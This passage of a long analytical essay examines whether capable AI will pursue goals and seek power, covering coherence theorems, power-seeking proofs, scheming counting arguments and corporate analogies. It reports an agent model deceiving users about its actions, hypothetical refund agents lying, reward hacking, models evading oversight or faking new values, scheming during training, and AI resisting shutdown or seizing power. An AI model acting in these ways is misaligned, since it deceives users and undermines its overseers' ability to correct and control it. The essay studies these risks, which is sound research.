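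Non-agentic AI has far less funding. LawZero has raised a little over $35 million in total. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, which is about $35 million every seven hours. Much of OpenAI's spending is unrelated to agents, but the difference suggests how hard it would be for Scientist AI to catch up without help from governments or the large companies.

Drexler was partly right. He expected agents to be products with particular jobs, and much of what people do with Dots fits that description. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* describes how one handled bounded tasks for the journalist Casey Newton, who was testing it. It turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule, and helped to fill in an insurance form by finding the lease and looking things up on city websites. But OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people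 in ChatGPT* also advertises "ongoing responsibilities", such as looking for new customers as a business grows, and promises that Dots will "find ways to help before you ask". These responsibilities have no end date, so they don't fit Drexler's definition of a service well.

Grace's point about predictability has held up better than her picture of demand. In OpenAI's own example, a Dot notices that a television has become cheaper but starts a refund request only after the user approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that the payment feature also requires approval for purchases. In September, OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. This is the kind of commercial pressure against unreliable systems that Grace described. The case also shows that ordinary training can produce a system its developers didn't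 want, and that commercial pressure works only on faults somebody finds.

A company selling an AI can also want something different from what its customers want. Meta plans to pay for Muse by taking a cut of transactions. An agent trained to increase Meta's revenue might encourage people to buy things they don't need while appearing helpful and predictable.

The market has shown that people want AI that acts on their behalf, and that companies will build it even when it is expensive and its safety problems are public. This answers one part of the objection. Anyone who still hopes that advanced AI will consist only of tools needs a reason to expect this demand to disappear, or a law that stops companies from meeting it.

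We can't tell from sales figures how strongly these agents pursue their goals. A weak pseudo-agent and something close to a utility maximiser might both book the right yoga class, but they would behave differently if the usual method failed. If a shop refused a refund for a television, a weak pseudo-agent would report the refusal, or perhaps try the shop's complaints form. A system that pursued the refund more strongly might invent a fault in the television, or hide from its user how it got the money.

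## Money pumps: the argument that capable systems become coherent

Some people who worry about AI think what buyers want won't matter much in the end. They argue that a system with inconsistent preferences keeps losing things it values, that a capable enough system will act to stop these losses, and that only a utility maximiser can avoid them completely. If they are right, even a modest assistant might turn into a maximiser as it became more capable.

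### Going round in circles

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will always pay a cent to swap what it has for something it prefers. It has A and a dollar when it meets a trader who owns B and C.

| Trade | What the agent holds | Its money |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | $1.00 |
| Pays a cent to swap A for C | C | $0.99 |
| Pays a cent to swap C for B | B | $0.98 |
| Pays a cent to swap B for A | A | $0.97 |

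The agent liked every trade, but it is back where it started and three cents poorer. The trader can repeat this 33 times, leaving the agent with one cent. Philosophers call this a money pump. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019) illustrates it with pizza toppings. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* relays a version by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and so spends a lot of money on taxis.

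The agent has failed by its own standards, because it could have kept both A and the dollar. Such a plan is "dominated", meaning that another available plan is better in at least one way the agent cares about and worse in none.

### The four axioms

A cycle is only one kind of inconsistency. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences amount to maximising expected utility. Their theorem covers choices between gambles as well as certain outcomes, and it has four conditions, or axioms:

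- Completeness: given any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, as long as the other 70% is the same in both gambles.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then it will give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of A is high enough, but not if the chance is too low.

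An agent whose preferences satisfy all four acts as though it gave every outcome a number, called a utility, and always chose the option with the highest average utility. No other agent can be described this way. We can find the numbers by setting the utility of A at 1 and the utility of C at 0. If the agent is indifferent between having B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, the utility of B is 0.7. The agent will therefore refuse to trade B for an even chance of A or C, which has an average utility of only 0.5.

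The argument about AI combines this theorem with money pumps:

1. An agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated plans.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI won't follow dominated plans.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will act as though it maximises expected utility.

Yudkowsky defends the second step by arguing that a lot of effort in development and training goes into removing waste. His version is a little more careful than the one above, because he claims only that people couldn't predict an advanced AI's inconsistencies in advance, not that it would have none. If a person could spot an easy way for the AI to stop wasting money, the AI or the process that produced it should have found that improvement already.

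### Everything maximises something

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), pointed out that any behaviour can be described as maximising expected utility. For any robot, we can list what it would do after every possible history of the world so far, then define a utility function that gives it one point whenever it does what is on the list and zero otherwise. In symbols, *U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the robot would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 if it wouldn't.

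Suppose the robot lies on the floor and twitches left, right and right again. It scores all three points, and a robot that twitched differently at any step would score less. The first robot is therefore a perfect utility maximiser, even if a random number generator controls its motors.

The same trick lets us describe the agent in the money pump as coherent. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and back also ends up where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted the trip. The agent might likewise want a history in which it swaps A for C, C for B and B for A. The axioms allow this because they restrict how preferences fit together, not what the preferences are about.

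A commenter on Shah's post suggested that a robot that valued twitching might seize resources to keep twitching. Shah replied that he had invented the robot's utility function afterwards to fit its behavior, and that the robot isn't trying to maximize it. He added that a robot controlled by random numbers stays broken when it breaks down.

He also asked readers to imagine an AI that could predict everything with certainty. It would never face a gamble, so the axioms about gambles would never apply. The conclusion that AI will kill everyone would then have to follow from little more than transitivity, which ought to seem suspicious.

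Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's logic but thinks he misses a connection between predictive usefulness and goal-directedness. The utility function for the twitching robot only lists its movements, so it doesn't help anyone predict them. Fernandez argues that if treating a system as a utility maximiser is a useful way to predict it, the system's behaviour will look goal-directed.

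Yudkowsky thinks Shah's objection misses the point. Developers usually train AI by scoring what it achieves, and a system that keeps returning to where it started achieves less. Training should therefore eliminate a preference for circular histories, even if that preference is consistent.

This is a good reason to expect some AI systems to care about outcomes, but it comes from how developers train AI, not from the axioms. A developer who scored a system on something else, such as whether it followed a procedure, might get a different result. Shah claimed only that being intelligent doesn't by itself give a system goals, which seems right. He later said that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, would probably produce goal-directed systems.

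### Pressure from the inside

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that a system can look consistent to an outsider and still be in conflict with itself. Her example is an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week, or $52 more a year, for less than the original membership offered.

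Suppose the assistant's internal preference is simply for its owner to have more money and a better membership, but it weighs the two differently each time. It is then failing by its own standards and has a reason to change, even though an outsider could say that it wanted exactly that series of deals.

Grace describes three ways this reason could have an effect. The system might correct itself, its developers might correct it, or more consistent systems might outcompete it. The third doesn't require any system to change. One participant in the discussion of Shah's post imagined a pretend stock market for teenagers who don't care about the money and only want share prices to hit funny numbers like 666. Anybody could exploit them. Another participant answered that the teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the market to people who traded consistently.

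Grace also argues that consistency usually makes a system more goal-directed. Suppose an agent will sometimes trade a red ball for ten blue ones and sometimes trade fifteen blue ones for a red. It loses five blue balls each time it does both. The obvious fix is to settle on a rate in between, such as twelve. The agent then wants much the same things as before but wastes less. This is far more likely than the agent coming to care only about some exact sequence of twitches. An agent that stops undoing its own work will generally have more effect on the world.

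Shah and Grace agreed about most of this. Shah accepted that an agent with some weak goals has a reason to pursue them more consistently, though he didn't know how strong the effect would be. He doubted the earlier step, from intelligence to having any goals at all. Grace thought the pressure to become coherent probably didn't exist for a system with no goals, and might be weak over much of the range between such a system and a utility maximiser. A tidying robot made of if-then rules, Grace's example of a weak pseudo-agent, might never be under that pressure.

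### Repairs that don't help

By 2022, Grace had noticed a further problem, which is that an inconsistent agent has to use its own inconsistent mind to decide what to fix. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. But the cycle remains, because the agent still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, and now considers bananas, oranges and pears equally good.

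Grace calls the new preferences exactly as incoherent as the old ones, but they are slightly better in that the agent loses less money. If each real improvement cost a cent, the old agent would lose three cents trading from an apple to a pear, an orange, a banana and back to an apple. The new one would lose two, because it would swap the pear for the orange without paying.

If the agent makes two more repairs of the same kind, setting pears equal to apples and then apples equal to bananas, nobody can pump it, but it also no longer cares which fruit it gets. It has become perfectly consistent by giving up its goals, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts. Grace guesses that unhelpful repairs are less common than helpful ones, but says she doesn't know.

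Grace had already noted in 2021 that it isn't clear an inconsistent agent should want to become consistent. Suppose an agent values an apple at exactly one dollar and also at exactly two. It then has as much reason to think that one dollar is as good as two as to think that it isn't, so losing a dollar isn't obviously bad from its point of view. People in this situation usually try to resolve the inconsistency, but that may be because they already believe two dollars are better than one.

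### The egg and the album

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, disputed the argument's first step. He reviewed the theorems people cite for it and concluded that none of them establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention dominated plans. "Dutch book" arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that must lose money, but this restricts what an agent believes, not what it prefers. The complete class theorem, which is about dominated plans, assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

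Thornley thinks an AI could be advanced without satisfying the completeness axiom. An agent can violate completeness and still choose something whenever it has to, because it can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either one will make you prefer it, but if you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not make you prefer the egg. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap, and an agent that has one can't be described as maximising expected utility.

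There is a money pump for agents with gaps, which he credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang. In terms of the egg and the album, it goes like this:

1. The agent has the egg and a dollar. A trader offers it the album for both. It has no preference either way, so it might accept.
2. The trader then offers the egg, without the dollar, for the album. Again it has no preference, so it might accept.
3. If it accepts both times, it has the egg but not the dollar, and it could have had both.

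Thornley answers that the agent can refuse to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. At the first step, the agent gave up the egg and the dollar. The egg alone is worse, so at the second step the agent keeps the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg to the album, and it can't end up with a certain loss.

Thornley proves that the rule never forces an agent to take something even worse than the option it rules out, provided the agent knows which trades are coming, can predict its own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the rule forbids an option because it is worse than the egg and dollar, and the only alternative is worse still. Then everything on offer at the second step is worse than the egg and dollar, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept them. An agent that doesn't know which trades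 are coming may well lose out, but then one can blame its ignorance rather than its preferences.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had suggested that an agent instead trade only for something it strictly prefers. That also defeats the pump, because the agent never gives up the egg and dollar. But suppose it starts with the egg alone, and can swap it for the album and then the album for the egg and a dollar. Wentworth's rule makes it refuse the first swap, so it misses a free dollar. Thornley's rule alone doesn't prevent this mistake either, because the agent hasn't yet turned down anything better than the egg. The agent also has to look ahead and see where the first swap leads.

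In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson offers a stronger pump, meant to force a loss on the agent at every step. It relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get, so the lost dollar is irrelevant once the agent has the album. But Gustafsson was writing about what is rational, while the argument about AI is a prediction. That prediction requires assuming that advanced AI never lets the options it has turned down affect its later choices. Thornley sees no reason to assume this, given how useful his rule is. Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so they don't apply to agents with gaps in their preferences.

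Thornley's critics objected first to his title. One said that there are obviously theorems about coherence, and that denying this is like denying that there are theorems about voting because their assumptions don't always hold. Thornley replied that people can use the word "coherence" as they like, but that the first step of the argument is unproven on any definition.

The critic also said that hardly anyone believes an advanced AI must maximise expected utility in every situation, and that an AI might break the axioms in some tiny way that never comes up and be just as dangerous. Thornley answered that he was attacking a weaker claim, that any agent that isn't a utility maximiser will follow a dominated plan in at least one possible situation. His rule is a counterexample to that claim.

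A more practical challenge was to describe a powerful, useful AI that has incomplete preferences but isn't obviously stupid. Thornley said he was working on it, and in 2024 he proposed deliberately giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they wouldn't try to prevent people from shutting them down. His rule does make an agent look more decisive as it makes more choices. Once it has turned down the egg and dollar, it chooses the album over the egg as reliably as if it had always preferred the album. But Thornley only needs to show that an agent can consistently avoid guaranteed losses without being a utility maximiser, and his rule shows that.

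### Is it worth being unexploitable?

The philosopher Adam Bales examined the rest of the argument in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, which PhilPeople lists as a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*. He is more willing than Thornley to accept a money pump for completeness, but he notes that nobody has found one for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a cent to avoid a 10% chance of some outcome, a 0.01% chance, or any smaller chance. That may be odd, but it isn't a certain loss, because each payment makes an outcome the agent wants to avoid less likely.

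This exception could matter for safety. Suppose an AI refuses to lie for any gain. It prefers making $100 to making nothing, and making nothing to telling a lie, but it won't accept any gamble between the $100 and the lie, however good the odds. That breaks continuity, so the AI isn't a utility maximiser in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, and no one has shown how to money-pump it. But nearly everything an assistant does carries some tiny chance of leading to a lie, so an AI that took the rule literally might do nothing at all.

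Bales also doubts that advanced AI would bother to become completely unexploitable. His example is a company whose three directors vote on three plans.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Each director's preferences are consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Real companies use majority voting in competitive markets and survive, presumably because hardly anyone can money-pump them, or because voting has other advantages.

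To exploit an AI in this way, someone would need to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right things to trade. Even if an AI satisfied every axiom, someone could still exploit it by giving it false information, threatening it, or knowing more about the stock market. Teaching it finance might therefore be a better use of effort than making its preferences perfectly consistent. Full consistency is also computationally intractable for an agent that represents the world in much detail.

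An inconsistent AI designing its successor might have a further reason not to fix the inconsistency. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor instead preferred A to C, it might pay to swap C for A, which the original AI would consider a change for the worse.

Bales thinks the drawbacks of complete consistency probably outweigh the benefits. That seems plausible for a single agent, but companies run many copies of the same AI model. A flaw that costs each copy an average of a dollar a year is hardly worth fixing in one copy, but it would be worth spending up to a million dollars a year to fix it in a million copies. Someone who discovered the flaw in one copy could also try to exploit it in all the others. Developers therefore have more reason to remove common and expensive inconsistencies from AI than a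 company has to reform its board, but still little reason to remove rare ones.

### What kind of pressure is left

No theorem shows that capable systems must become utility maximisers. Grace and Bales both accept some form of a weaker claim, that systems which already have preferences probably face some pressure to become more consistent, especially in situations they often meet and where mistakes have serious consequences.

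Nobody knows how strong this pressure is, but the human case suggests it can be weak. Suppose someone offers you either a million dollars for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. But when the choice is between an 11% chance of a million and a 10% chance of five million, many of the same people take the second. This second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of a million removed from each, so the independence axiom requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11% chance too. Grace notes that people still show this pattern, known as the Allais paradox, even though the pressure has had hundreds of thousands of years to act on them. She adds that AI might change much faster, since computers have already done things that took humans that long to achieve.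 Researchers have begun to measure how consistent language models' preferences are.

Even a strong pressure towards consistency wouldn't determine what an AI wanted. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* grants Shah's point that consistency doesn't logically require goal-directed behaviour. It doesn't require ruthlessness either. An assistant could value each dollar it recovers for its owner at one point and each lie it tells at minus 10,000, and its preferences could still satisfy all four axioms. If a shop refused to refund $500 for a television, the assistant might try every honest way to get the money back, but it wouldn't invent a fault. It might lie to recover $20,000, so its owner would be relying on the penalty being large enough. Making the assistant more consistent would make its search for refunds less wasteful, but it wouldn't reduce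 the penalty for lying.

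## From having a goal to seeking power

An AI could pursue its goals consistently and still be harmless if the best way to achieve them didn't involve taking power from people. The basic case assumes that, for most goals, it would. The usual reason given is instrumental convergence. Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) expected almost any capable agent, whatever its final goals, to want to survive, keep its current goals, improve its own thinking and gather resources. For example, an AI that only wanted to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers, and couldn't continue if someone switched it off. Bostrom added that people might threaten such a system, and that their bodies are physical resources it could use.

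### Two claims about power

Instrumental convergence can mean that power would be useful for many different goals or, more strongly, that taking over the world is the best plan for most goals an AI might have. The basic case needs something close to the stronger claim, but the usual examples support only the weaker one.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that a billion dollars would help with many of Gallow's goals, but Gallow won't try to become a billionaire because the attempt would take more time than the money is worth and might well fail. Under some definitions of power, the weak claim that power is useful is trivial. If power means being able to get what you want without giving anything up, more of it is always useful. But so is being able to dance the Macarena without giving anything up, and that is no reason to expect a superintelligent AI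 to spend its time dancing.

Thorstad adds that agents usually care about several things. He could use the money from a bank robbery, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he knew he would get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The amount of power matters too, since most people want a salary, but few would rob a bank and hardly any want to rule the world. The basic case works only if an AI wants power so much that it would accept humanity's permanent loss of control to get it.

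### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize the idea mathematically. To illustrate their argument, suppose a robot can go left or right. Left leads to a single end state, W, and right leads to a junction with paths to three others, X, Y and Z. The robot stays forever in whichever end state it reaches, and its goal is to maximize its long-run reward.

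If we draw the rewards for the four end states independently from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal three times in four. Going right also gives the robot more power, which Turner and colleagues define as how well an agent could do on average across many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the robot can expect 0.5 after going left and 0.75, the average of the best of three random draws, after going right.

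The theorem doesn't depend on that particular distribution. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the largest reward on the right. Turner and colleagues proved a general version, in which "most" reward functions means most of the ways to rearrange the rewards.

For most reward functions, it is optimal for the robot to avoid being switched off. Similarly, most reward functions in the video game Pac-Man make it optimal to stay alive, because being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other states within reach. This is true even though most of these reward functions have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

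The proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally, that there are finitely many states, and that the agent knows which one it is in. It also requires a symmetry in the environment, so that one action's options include a matching copy of the other's. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. If the robot in the example cared only about its next step, it would compare W with the junction and be equally likely to go either way.

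Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to hold more widely. A later chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to behaviour that an AI learns in training. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to choose good reward functions. They hadn't proved that power-seeking agents would disempower anyone else, and only conjectured that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

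Thorstad thinks most of the argument should be about this conjecture. The theorem is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and an AI can do both without conquering anyone. Resistance to shutdown would make a hostile AI much harder to stop, but it doesn't explain why the AI would be hostile.

An older model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, comes closer to describing actual harm. As Thorstad (2024) explains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the model divides the universe into regions and lets a superintelligent agent move resources between them. The agent will drain any region it doesn't care about if it can use the resources elsewhere. People living in such a region would be harmed, but only because the model lets the agent be indifferent to what happens there, and the main question is whether a real AI would be indifferent to people.

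Thorstad's other objection is that the theorem counts available states, which may be a poor guide to what an AI will do. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, most reward functions make it optimal to go there. So if the number of available states were a good guide, we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland.

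The small example has the same problem. If we split W into five slightly different versions, the chance that going right is optimal drops from three in four to three in eight, though nothing on the right has changed. A defender of the theorem could answer that an AI will care more about differences in the outside world than about which sheep it is counting. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about the AI's goals, and the theorem was meant to apply to agents whose goals we don't know.

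### What an agent with random goals would do

Because we don't know what goals a superintelligent agent would have, Gallow asks what one called Sia would do if its desires were random. In a single choice between two actions with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, however the choice is set up. This is because for every set of desires that favours one action, there is an opposite set that favours the other.

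Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more options or faces a series of choices. Sia tends to prefer actions that leave less to chance, actions that preserve its current desires, and actions that lead to more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered one of ten prizes each day, and the game ends when it accepts one. It should wait on the first day unless that prize is its favourite, so it waits nine times in ten. The theorem relies on the same reasoning.

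But having more choices isn't the same as having power, or even as staying alive. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing can lead to many more choices, so the bias favours playing.

The biases can also conflict. Many possible plans may start with seizing power, which makes Sia more likely to prefer one of them, but such plans also tend to be unpredictable. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow admitted having no idea which bias would be stronger. A choice can also be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't pick either.

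The bias towards preserving desires matters most for safety, because it gives Sia a reason to stop people from correcting it. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. An AI might still try to keep them if it predicted that changing them would lead to an outcome it currently dislikes.

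*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends part of the original idea. Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility, though he doubts the coherence arguments for expecting this. Suppose position A lets an agent do everything it could do from position B and more. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose A than B. If A extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose A, and it will accept at least a small loss or risk to get there.

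This covers several items on Bostrom's list, with some idealisation. An agent that survives can still do nothing, which leads to much the same result as dying. An agent that gets free information can ignore it. Extra money or computing power can help with almost anything.

As Tarsney acknowledges, real choices are seldom this neat, because gaining one option usually means losing another, as when a politician gives up a quiet private life. Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power predicts what agents with unknown goals will choose.

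To see why, suppose there are four possible outcomes. One kind of power lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to 50%, leaving about 17% for each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the others should prefer the first kind. An agent that wants one outcome and doesn't care about the others should prefer the second, which gives it a 50% chance of getting that outcome instead of 33%. So which kind of power is greater depends on the agent's goal.

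Absolute power is the one important exception, because an agent that could bring about any outcome it liked with certainty could not be in a better position, whatever its goals. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is very informative about an AI with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, but relatively uninformative about one in a world like ours, where nobody can hope for that much power and seeking it is dangerous.

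### The price of a takeover

Grace had made a similar point less formally. One of her goals is a good romance. Taking over the universe would help a little with that if it took no effort, but it would take enormous effort and resources, so she doesn't consider it. The same is true of nearly every human goal. Taking over would probably be easier for an advanced AI, but she asks whether it would be enough easier to turn a laughable plan into the best one. In her example, AI systems try to maximise Amazon's market share, more or less legally. People end up buying far too much from Amazon, but killing everyone is never the best way to sell more.

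Suppose that in the earlier example, going right means attempting a takeover, which succeeds with some probability and otherwise leaves the robot with nothing. Rewards are again spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Chance that the takeover succeeds | Share of reward functions that favour trying, with 3 end states to choose from | The same, with 1,000 end states |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 99.9% |
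| 50% | 37.5% | About 50% |
| 10% | 7.5% | About 10% |
| 1% | 0.75% | About 1% |

With these rewards, the share of agents that would try is never higher than the chance of success, however many options a takeover would open up. This supports Grace. But the result depends on how the agents value the alternatives. Suppose there are 1,001 end states and each agent wants only one of them. Going left is then worthless to nearly all of these agents, which Tarsney calls "hard to please", so 99.9% of them would attempt a takeover with a 10% chance of success. If each agent dislikes only one end state and is content with the rest, which Tarsney calls being "easy to please", 0.1% would try.

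Some people have told Gallow that seeking power would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small is already assuming something about its desires. This is true of drawbacks such as lost time or harm to others. But the chance of failure doesn't depend on what the AI wants, and it should fall as AI gets stronger relative to everyone who might resist. Grace's objection is therefore strong for AI slightly more capable than people, and much weaker for AI that could be nearly sure of winning.

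### The exchange over survival stories

A published debate concerned the same gap between wanting some power and wanting enough power to destroy humanity. "AI Survival Stories", by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, starts from the argument that AI will become extremely powerful and then destroy humanity. It considers four ways people might survive: technical barriers could stop progress, people could ban the research, AI could have goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. The paper raises problems for each, and uses instrumental convergence to challenge the hope that AI will have safe goals.

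Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, answers that a father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but this doesn't mean he should always want more. Countries also pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and come into conflict, but anyone arguing that they will destroy humanity would have to explain how, perhaps by discussing nuclear weapons and the people who control them. Svarc thinks anyone making the same argument about AI should have to show that, for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power even to the point of destroying humanity gives an AI its best chance of getting what it wants overall.

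In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this. They say they meant only to give reasons for thinking alignment is less likely to succeed, not to prove that it will fail. They also point out that countries keep the peace partly by deterring one another, which works only if each can do the other serious damage. People may have no way to deter an AI vastly more powerful than they are.

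Their most interesting suggestion is that the danger depends on how people treat AI. If developers constantly destroy AI systems to replace them with better ones, take what they produce and frustrate most of their goals, those systems have less to lose by attempting a takeover. Suppose a failed takeover would leave an AI with nothing. If cooperating gives it 60% of what it could get by winning, it needs a better than 60% chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile. If cooperating gives it only 5%, it needs just over a 5% chance.

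Cappelen and colleagues divide the risk into three probabilities: that an AI will seek power and self-preservation, that people will treat it very badly, and that these together will lead to catastrophe. If these were, for illustration, 50%, 40% and 20%, the risk from this route would be 4%. They say that, for their purposes, instrumental convergence need only lower the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points. This is a sensible use of the idea, but the basic case needs a much stronger conclusion.

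### Training doesn't draw goals from a hat

Most of these results treat an AI's goals as random, or at least unknown. In a 2023 report, Carlsmith discussed a related argument about scheming, which is when an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. An AI with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to scheme, because good behaviour helps it get through training with its goal intact. Schemers could therefore have many different goals, while an AI that values good behaviour for its own sake needs goals close to the ones its developers intended. If both kinds do equally well in training, and there are far more possible schemers, training might seem likely to produce one. Carlsmith treated this "counting argument" as a reason to take scheming seriously, not as a way to calculate its probability.

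In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that the same reasoning would lead us to expect neural networks to fail at nearly everything. Suppose a network has to sort 1,024 possible inputs into two groups, and its developers train it on 1,000 of them. There are about 17 million ways to sort the other 24, and only one is completely correct. If training picked among these ways at random, the network would get about half of those 24 right. Real networks often do far better, because training strongly favours some patterns over others.

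One critic answered that networks generalise well partly because researchers spent years finding methods that make them do so, and that nobody yet has similar methods for preventing scheming. This is a fair reply to anyone reassured by the comparison. But the counting argument still fails, because the number of possible goals matters much less than how likely training is to produce each one. Suppose 1,000 scheming goals and 10 good ones would all do equally well in training. If training is equally likely to produce each goal, the chance of a schemer is 99%. If each good goal is a thousand times likelier than each scheming one, the chance of a schemer falls to about 9%.

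We don't know those weights for advanced AI, but simple systems provide some evidence about the kinds of mistakes that training produces. Thorstad describes an agent trained to open chests with keys. It learned to value the keys as well, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another system was rewarded for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low, so it put a bucket over its head. Neither of these bad outcomes was random. The first agent pursued something closely connected with its task, and the second did what its developers had rewarded rather than what they wanted.

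Thorstad thinks this matters a great deal for the theorems. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. We can swap those two values on paper, and if we add blackmail and murder to the list, nearly every rearrangement makes him a criminal. But that doesn't mean he came close to being one, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. He also complains that the theorems' agents are intelligent enough to overpower humanity, yet apparently can't understand why they shouldn't.

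To test this, he told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, a scenario suggested by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that such models understand what people mean by a goal like curing cancer, but weak evidence about what a more powerful system would do, because a system can know what people want and still pursue something else. Cappelen and colleagues mention experiments in which models tried to escape oversight or pretended to have accepted new values.

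Training therefore probably produces goals close to the ones developers reward, including those they reward by mistake. Such goals are much better than randomly drawn ones, but closeness alone doesn't make them safe. An AI that wants a few extra keys is a nuisance, while one that wants as many keys as possible is hard to satisfy and might have a use for all of the planet's resources. The risk depends on how often training produces goals that are both hard to satisfy and unrestrained by concern for people, which theorems about random goals can't establish.

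### Corporations

Grace's comparison between AI and corporations applies to power as well as to goals. Corporations seek power and cause some real problems, but their goals overlap enough with people's that many people are broadly glad they exist. Governments and other groups can usually keep the problems under control.

Jenner and Treutlein answer that corporations can't outgrow humanity. A corporation relies on people to do its work, and even a workforce of two million is only about one person in 4,000 worldwide. It can't hire much faster than people are willing to join, and its employees have families, consciences and votes. AI systems could make copies of themselves and might eventually do most of the world's thinking.

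Grace would presumably reply that both the amount of thinking and its purpose matter. Most AI labour will at first go into the jobs people assign, but even a small share spent on seizing power could be a lot. If AI did a tenth as much thinking as humanity does, and 1% of that went into seizing power, that 1% would equal the thinking of about eight million people, or four times the workforce of that very large corporation. Whether this would be enough depends on how well the AI systems could coordinate, and on how much other AI labour went into stopping them.

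History also suggests that strong opponents restrain corporations more than modest goals do. The East India Company was a trading business, but it overpowered local rulers where it could, and it came to govern much of India with an army of over 200,000 soldiers. It didn't try to wipe out the population, because it wanted their labour and taxes. Most of its soldiers were Indian, and after many of them rebelled in 1857, the British government took over its territories. An AI system with an AI workforce wouldn't need people's labour or taxes in the same way, and it wouldn't have human soldiers who might rebel. But it would still depend on people for as long as they ran the power stations and chip factories.

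## Tests of goal pursuit in language models

Most arguments about whether capable AI will have goals predate today's systems, which researchers can test directly. Researchers have measured how consistent language models' preferences are, whether those preferences affect what the models do, and how hard the models work towards goals that people give them. In 2026, agents also misbehaved in situations that nobody had designed to test their goals.

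### Consistent preferences

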